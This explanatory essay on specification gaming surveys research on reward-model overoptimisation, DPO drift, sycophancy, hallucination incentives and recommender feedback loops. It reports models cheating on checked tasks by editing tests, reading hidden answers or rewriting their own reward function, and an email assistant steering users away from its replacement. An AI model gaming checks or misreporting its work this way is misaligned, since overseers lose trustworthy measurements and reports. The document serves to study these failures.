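The clearest difference from the medical classifiers is that these agents' scores can stay high. The pneumonia network's score fell at an unfamiliar hospital, but the boat will keep outscoring human players at the same game. The arm will keep earning its grasping reward as long as the program measures the brick from the wrong point, and the same could happen on a real robot with the same reward.

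People found these exploits by watching the agents, which is easy when the agent is a boat on a screen. A harmful exploit would be much harder to spot in a system that sets insulin doses, where the damage might appear only in patients' health or bills. Removing a known exploit isn't always enough. After the StarCraft researchers stopped the agents from scoring points from regenerating shields, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

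## How optimisation exploits the errors of a learned reward model

The boat's reward came from the rules of a game, and the robot arm's came from a few lines of code. For many tasks nobody can write such a rule, although people can easily tell a good result from a bad one. Engineers can then use supervised learning to train a *reward model* that predicts human judgements, and use its predictions as the reward for training another model, usually by RL. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

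### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a version for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent and chose the better clip in each pair. Meanwhile, the agent kept training to increase the reward predicted by the reward model, which kept training on all the comparisons so far. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips.

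With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. If they prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and *r* is the reward model's score, the loss is

−log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers *a*. If *a* scores two points more than *b*, that probability is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the person preferred *a* and 2.13 if they preferred *b*. This is the cross-entropy loss of the pneumonia networks, with the person's choice as the label. It is calculated only on answers that people compared, so the score of any other answer depends on how the network generalises.

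### The hand in front of the ball

In the same research, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, it instead moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

If people preferred the clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, the reward model predicted their preference correctly. The error was in the labels, because people could not see what they were supposed to judge.

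Another failure in the study came from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Pong using comparisons between clips of play, computed from the game's real score, so the labels were correct. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent's play moved away from what those clips contained.

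### A large model in place of people

Measuring such errors precisely takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

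They used two methods of optimisation, RL and *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. This method involves no RL and doesn't change the language model's parameters.

The researchers used the *KL divergence* to measure how far each method had moved from the original model. It is the average, over the answers that the new procedure gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If nothing has changed, it is zero. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the simple case of a procedure that keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set. If the set makes up a thousandth of the original answers, each answer in it becomes 1,000 times more likely, and the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which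 is 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score *R*:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- RL: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and between proxies. Both curves rise and then fall. The fall is overoptimisation, where answers that the proxy scored higher got lower scores from the gold model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the RL curve at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

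The table works through the best-of-*n* curve with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For *n* = 1,000, the score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. With these constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives only a slightly higher score than choosing from four.

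Gao and colleagues chose the formulas after trying several, so a good fit to the data they used to choose them would prove little. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000 well. The RL formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

### What changed the curves

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell, and the best gold scores were higher. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A proxy that guesses has an average loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

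The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This differs from the motorway experiment, in which larger networks found a worse exploit, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

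RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher gold score before the decline. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, and RL's larger KL divergence doesn't make it safer.

Many developers keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

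The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much noisier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model's scores are evidently imperfect too, but the experiment treats them as correct by definition, so it leaves out any error in the labels themselves, such as the one in the grasping task.

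### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the reward model would explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer with a proxy score two points above the mean would then have a gold score one point above the mean, on average. Half of the apparent gain would be noise, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still yield better answers on average.

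Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length no longer improves them.

The theoretical paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If they are rare enough ("light-tailed"), relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true quality. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the original model, so a KL penalty does not always prevent overoptimisation.

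*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how much additional data helps. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached, with *n* up to 8,192, grew roughly in line with √(log *M*). This is very slow growth, since raising *M* from 1,000 to a million increases √(log *M*) by only 41%. The pattern held when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

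The exact formula is less certain, since log *M* fitted almost as well in several of the tests. Both formulas imply that each improvement needs many times more data. In the simplified model behind the researchers' theory, the KL divergence that developers can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of *M*. Like Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* tests, these experiments involved no RL training. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

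### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on fixed comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a fact about RL with a KL penalty. If λ is the strength of the penalty and π_ref the original model, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ).

Solving for the reward gives *r* = λ log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The comparison loss uses only differences between scores, so this term cancels. The DPO loss is therefore the comparison loss with λ log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without the model generating any answers.

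Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most models were at their best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the related methods.

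With DPO, the training loss and the accuracy on the comparisons were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries, so they did not reveal the problem. Correcting for length did not remove it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which does not determine how much probability a model gives to answers outside the data. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison that favours A over B and one that favours B over A. If the original model gave A and B equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the new model also does so. A model that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though C appears in neither comparison. In a small simulated task with only one comparison, DPO and related methods shifted probability to answers outside the data.

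DPO's curves look like those for RL, but the cause may be different. DPO trains on fixed labels without sampling answers, so it does not search for high-scoring ones. It can still drift towards answers the labels do not cover. The evidence is limited because it comes from fairly small models and uses GPT-4 as a substitute for human readers.

### A supervised loss on the model's own answers

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, kept the reward model but replaced the RL step. Their method repeats a short cycle:

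1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, for example 16.
2. A reward model scores them, and the method keeps only the best.
3. The language model trains on that answer with an ordinary supervised loss, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

Without the KL penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to different questions. With a substantial penalty, the rewards were slightly lower and the answers stayed almost as varied as before. Some of the models the team trained also produced odd outputs, such as apologetic refusals to answer, claims to work in technical support at a large company, and irrelevant platitudes.

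The supervised loss made training more reliable. During the search for good settings, 37% of the RL runs failed with an exploding loss, but none of the SuperHF runs did. However, stable training does not protect against reward hacking. When GPT-4 compared answers from eight models, both RL models and one of the two SuperHF models ranked well below the others, possibly because of overoptimisation. The other SuperHF model, which had first learned to follow instructions from human examples, ranked first.

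SuperHF is closer to RL than its loss suggests, because the reward model selects each label from the outputs of the model being trained. In effect, the selected output gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

Mukobi and colleagues measured progress with a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the same collection. The two models tended to score answers similarly, so the second would probably miss many of the errors that training had exploited in the first. A separate test set does not help much if both models have learned the same wrong cue.

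### Length and agreement

Answer length is the best-known wrong cue. The undated RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports, citing Eisenstein and colleagues, that RLHF "dramatically amplifies" a slight preference for length in the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that models trained with DPO also exploit length, especially smaller ones.

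*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts for which people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also warns that optimisation may shift to cues other than length, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users whether or not they are right. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each model had given the correct answer the highest score. When the researchers added a user's suggestion to the question, all five favoured agreement to a statistically significant degree, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested reward models on data with added sycophantic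 phrasing. A standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than a corresponding model trained on unaltered data, and 5.8 points less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data.

These two papers measured errors on fixed answers, before any optimisation. How much optimisation adds depends on its strength. In an idealised example, two kinds of answer are equally good, but people prefer the one that agrees with the user in 55% of comparisons. An accurate reward model then scores agreement log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the original model agrees half of the time, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

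| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

Even the last row requires a KL divergence of only 0.6, slightly less than that of best-of-4 sampling. A limit on KL divergence therefore does little to stop a model from exploiting a bias when a small change is enough to do so.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of policy in general. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(*r*/λ) is higher among agreeing answers than among the rest. When the penalty is weak, this average depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can be enough to make agreement more common. The paper concludes that optimisation can amplify sycophancy but doesn't create it. The bias must already be in the learned reward, and it will be if the people who made the comparisons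 favoured agreement.

### How a rare error becomes the usual result

A reward model can do very well on a test and still be a bad target for optimisation. For example, a reward model might rank answers perfectly except for one in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest possible score. On random pairs of answers, it would still pick the better one 99.8% of the time. The table shows how often best-of-*n* sampling would choose a worthless answer.

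| Answers drawn | Chance of choosing a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its average error on fixed data is tiny, but selecting for a high score makes the error more common with each extra answer. An attacker making adversarial examples similarly searches for an image that a classifier gets wrong, but with a reward model the search is part of normal training or use.

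The reward model's errors therefore come from supervised learning, and the search for high scores turns them into a serious problem. That search can use RL, but it can also use best-of-*n* or SuperHF. In all of these methods, the reward model's scores determine which of the language model's outputs are used or reinforced. DPO is hard to fit into this explanation because it deteriorates without any such search.

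The most direct remedy is to have people judge the outputs the search finds. Christiano and colleagues did this by collecting comparisons throughout training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting RL into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. They assume the constants stay the same across rounds, and they did not test the estimate. New comparisons can correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers, but they don't help when people repeat the same mistake. People comparing more of the grasping clips would still have thought the hand was holding the ball, so the researchers had to change the picture.

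## Language models trained by imitation and by reinforcement

Engineers usually train a large language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Engineers then often train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that by RL, with rewards from a reward model or from software that checks its answers. Because the same network goes through every stage, language models offer the closest available comparison between training by imitation and training by RL.

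Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which is supervised learning with what a person did or wrote as the labels. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as the pneumonia networks, with the next word as the label. Researchers often class pretraining as unsupervised, though, because nobody labels the text by hand.

### Likely text and true text

Predicting text is a flawed objective for a designer who wants true answers, because people often write false things. Suppose 60% of texts about breaking a mirror say it brings seven years of bad luck, and 40% say it has no such effect. A model that gives the two continuations these probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the true continuation a probability of 99% has an average loss of 2.77, so pretraining favours the first model. Always choosing that model's most likely answer then produces the superstition every time.

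Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call such answers *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. By contrast, when OpenAI's model GPT-3 answered 14812 to 1241 × 123, it made an ordinary mistake, since people don't commonly write that answer. A model that fits the training text better should make fewer ordinary mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

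To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The table gives the results for four sizes of GPT-3.

| Parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

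The share of true answers fell by almost half as models got larger, but the test counted "No comment" as true, and the small models more often gave answers with no useful content. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed among models above the smallest size. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which is better evidence because a model could not decline to answer.

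Lin and colleagues also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage by dropping questions that it consistently answered correctly. They did not filter questions this way with GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, and its share of true answers still fell from 43.6% in the smallest version to 26.8% in the largest. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from the misconceptions, not from the form of the questions.

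In a later appendix, the researchers reported that the trend did not hold for all newer models. The largest models from three developers improved with size again on the multiple-choice test. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, and Gopher was trained on text that its developers had filtered more heavily for quality. Anthropic's model had extra training to behave as if it had received a prompt asking for honest and helpful answers. Without this training, its scores fell with size, as in the older models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that several studies have since found that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions.

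In this case, training by imitation caused the gaming, and training on human preferences was one of the remedies. This remedy works only to the extent that the people judging the answers are better informed than the people who wrote the training text.

### Guessing when unsure

A model can also make up a falsehood that nobody has written. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They explain such *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods, with separate arguments about pretraining and grading.

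The argument about pretraining applies even if the training text contains no errors. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, drawn from a set *E* of plausible false statements. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of statements in *E*. The model's own rate of false statements then satisfies

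false statements ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at that threshold.

The factor of 2 is easiest to understand for false statements that the classifier accepts. If the model assigns a probability above 1/|*E*| to each of a tenth of the false statements, these make up more than a tenth of its output but only a twentieth of the test, because half the test consists of valid statements.

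Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't recognise a correct one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated model should hallucinate such facts at a rate close to, or above, the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Pretraining pushes models towards good calibration, because rescaling the probabilities of a systematically overconfident or underconfident model can lower its loss.

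The second argument explains why hallucinations persist through later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being correct therefore scores *p* on average, which is better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero.

For example, a model might reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on the other 40, it scores 70 on average. If it answers "I don't know" to them instead, it scores 60, although it gives no false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

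They propose that each question state a confidence level *t* and that each wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). The model that always guesses would now score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the one that admits ignorance would still score 60.

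The grading argument describes a clear case of specification gaming, since a model scores best by guessing when it doesn't know the answer. RL will reinforce guessing if developers use such a test as the reward, but even without RL, developers who keep whichever model scores best will also end up with one that guesses. The argument is a calculation, and Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both grading schemes to measure the difference.

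The pretraining argument is a weaker case of gaming. If the training text always states a birthday, a model that doesn't know the date scores best by spreading its probability over the possible dates, but it still can't outscore a model that knows the date.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside two others and treats the three as complementary, though they have different implications for remedies. One is a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The other account is that hallucination comes from RLHF, which can reward sycophancy.

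### Cheating on tasks that software checks

Developers increasingly train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The reward is typically 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. This avoids the errors of a reward model, but the checking program can have its own faults. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a model could define the function meant to test its solution, and a test that checked nothing earned the full reward. After the model had learned to exploit this fault through ordinary RL training, 49.8% of its answers to the kind of prompt used in training exploited it to get an incorrect solution accepted.

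Finished models can also cheat when tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time, not how long the model can run.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

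| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

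The result shows how gaming can spoil a measurement of what a model can do. It doesn't show that RL caused the gaming, because METR had no version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained without RL for comparison. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the models' cheating was easy to see. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

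### The same models before and after RL

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for gaming in a wider range of tasks. They built eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out a feedback link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
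| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description was missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email recommending a replacement for the assistant, more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that was wrong |
| Hard coding problems | The same |
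| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it would score highly |
| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a harmful action that promised a high reward |

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. On average across the settings, xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The intended behaviour is debatable in some settings, because a model that learns how the grader will score a question could reasonably treat that information as an instruction. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may be ambiguous.

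To test whether RL contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason at length before answering, mostly by RL on problems with checkable answers. In all four pairs, the second model gamed the tasks more often, by between 32% and 170% (a 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%). Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by 43% in the settings without coding and by 301% in those with coding. This difference may be because coding problems were common in the RL training.

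This is the most direct evidence here that RL training makes language models more prone to gaming. But the models in each pair also differ in ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress on complicated tasks such as data entry, so they never got far enough to cheat. An equally capable model trained only by imitation might have cheated as often.

The comparison between the two OLMo models, which showed the smallest increase, comes closest to ruling this out because both models had learned to reason, the first by imitating other models' written reasoning. The second still gamed the tasks 32% more often than the first, but its extra training included DPO as well as RL.

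Longer reasoning by itself had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both high and low reasoning settings gamed more at the high setting, but the error margins overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it. Telling models not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely gamed to begin with, but nobody can list every exploit in advance.

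The size of the effect varies widely in other comparisons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 56% increase for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test of tool use in which V3 exploited the task 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, an RL-trained relative of R1, did so 13.9% of the time, about 23 times as often. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

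RL training also removed some of the DeepSeek family's errors. Kalai and colleagues asked V3 ten times how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3". R1 reliably gets such questions right.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning in models that handle both images and text. Gaming was more common than average on examples where the RL-trained model earned a higher reward than the supervised one. In one test, the reward depended only on the format of the answer. RL raised the reward to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy to only 1.1 times. When the reward was based on the answer itself, much more of the gain in reward translated into accuracy, so the flaw in the reward mattered as well as the use of RL.

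*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further and attributes gaming to capable models optimising flawed objectives in general, rather than to particular training choices. It bases this on the finding that RL did not correct the failures of language models in a set of simple simulated worlds. This finding doesn't show how much RL adds to gaming, so it is compatible with the increases in the four pairs.

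A finished RL-trained model is usually newer, more capable and better at using tools than the model it replaces, so comparisons between finished models can't separate these differences from the effect of RL. Experiments that start from one model and change one thing can better isolate that effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used RL to train models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and known loopholes, and used the same environment with the loopholes closed to train models that did not game. *From Rebound to Remedy* used only models that had not yet gone through RL, because earlier RL could have strengthened or hidden the behaviour under study.

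### Whether RL adds gaming or passes it on

Even in a clean experiment, the conclusion can depend on whether researchers measure gaming as a share of all answers or only of accepted ones. Suppose that before RL, a model solves a problem correctly 8% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checking program accepts 2% of the time. The program rejects all its other answers. The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the relative odds of answers with the same reward unchanged, so if the penalty is weak, RL will lead to about 80% correct answers and 20% accepted wrong ones. Gaming has become ten times as common among all answers, but it still makes up a fifth of the accepted ones. Researchers could therefore correctly report either that RL amplified the gaming or that the model inherited it.

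Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether real training keeps the odds constant. They used 64 multiplication problems and a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checking program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some versions each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, while in others groups of problems, or all 64, shared one.

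The network first learned from examples, 3% of which demonstrated the accepted wrong answers. After this training, 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, RL reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share after RL averaged 16.0% but ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs, and the typical run ended slightly below the starting level. With training steps three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

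Because the problems share the network's parameters, training on one affects the others. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on the other problems as well, and training on a problem that rejects it lowers it. If nearly every problem accepts the answer, training mostly raises its probability. When the researchers gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer made almost no difference.

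The result may help explain why earlier studies disagree, but Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and a network that multiplies single digits is very different from a modern language model. If the result carries over to language models, a program that switches off its own tests would be more likely to spread than a wrong answer that passes one badly written test, because switching off the tests works on every coding problem. It would also matter which faults are repaired, since in the experiment two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checking program led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

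### Discovering an exploit and copying one

In RL, a model can discover an exploit without help, by producing the behaviour and finding that it scores well. Supervised training on fixed examples can only teach a model to copy exploits already in those examples, which can come from people or from other models. The safety case for imitation relies on this difference.

Khalifa and colleagues' experiments with number puzzles used both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The supervised examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test, but the test was flawed, so some of the solutions they kept were cheats. A flawed test can therefore affect supervised training too, because it determines which examples are used.

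The two training methods produced different kinds of cheating. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only by RL changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the examples first cheated almost exclusively by changing the test so that it accepted anything, as some of o4-mini's solutions had done. The larger model seems to have copied the method from those solutions, though the two models also differ in size.

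The researchers then removed the cheating solutions, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining examples, and ran the same RL. The model hardly ever cheated during RL and ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly. When the cheating solutions were included, it had cheated in 96% of its answers. In this case RL amplified an exploit that the model had already learned from the examples.

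In further tests with 2,000 examples and three smaller models, the researchers varied the share of cheating examples from 5% to 20%. The models with the fewest cheating examples were the slowest to start cheating during RL. One of the three reached a cheating rate of about 80% regardless of the share.

Cheating also spread to other tasks. Before any of this training, two models cheated in 3% and 4% of their solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. After both stages, they cheated in 38% and 41%. They could not edit the tests here, so they cheated by writing programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. A third model's rate was still 3% after the supervised stage and rose to 17% only after RL. Another language model judged which solutions were cheating, and it agreed reasonably well with human judges.

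Language models can sometimes discover exploits through trial and feedback, without RL training. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave language models a task that they could pass only by editing a checklist to show work they had not done. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. The researchers then showed the model its reward after each failure, asked it to reflect, and let it try again. It found the exploit in 2% of these series of attempts, and more capable models found it in up to 97%, all without any change to their parameters.

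The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts. As in SuperHF, the loss was supervised, but a reward had selected the examples. In two of three runs, the resulting model sometimes edited its own reward function in a new task, which models trained on examples from single attempts never did. The editing was very rare, and the training tasks rewarded only gaming, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it would in normal training.

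Where developers should look for exploits depends on whether a model copies them or discovers them. Before supervised training, developers can search the fixed set of examples, as Khalifa and colleagues did with an exact check of each solution. If a model generates its own attempts, developers have to keep checking new outputs throughout training.

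## A recommender whose predictions change its users

Supervised learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. This assumption holds in *offline learning*, where a model learns from a fixed dataset, as the pneumonia networks did. It can fail in *online learning*, where a model keeps learning from data that it helps to produce. For example, a news site might train a model to predict which articles people will click, but recommendations based on those predictions also affect what people come to like and whether they return.

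Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender that causes such a shift can become more accurate by making its users easier to predict, as well as by getting better at predicting them.

Suppose a model predicts sports fans' clicks correctly 90% of the time, and those of visitors with varied interests only 50% of the time. If each group makes up half of a site's visitors, the model's overall accuracy is 70%. If its recommendations drive away half of the second group, accuracy rises to about 77%, even though the model is no better at predicting any individual's clicks. Accuracy also rises if some of the remaining visitors become sports fans. Statisticians call a change in who the users are *covariate shift*,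 and a change in what a given user clicks *concept shift*.

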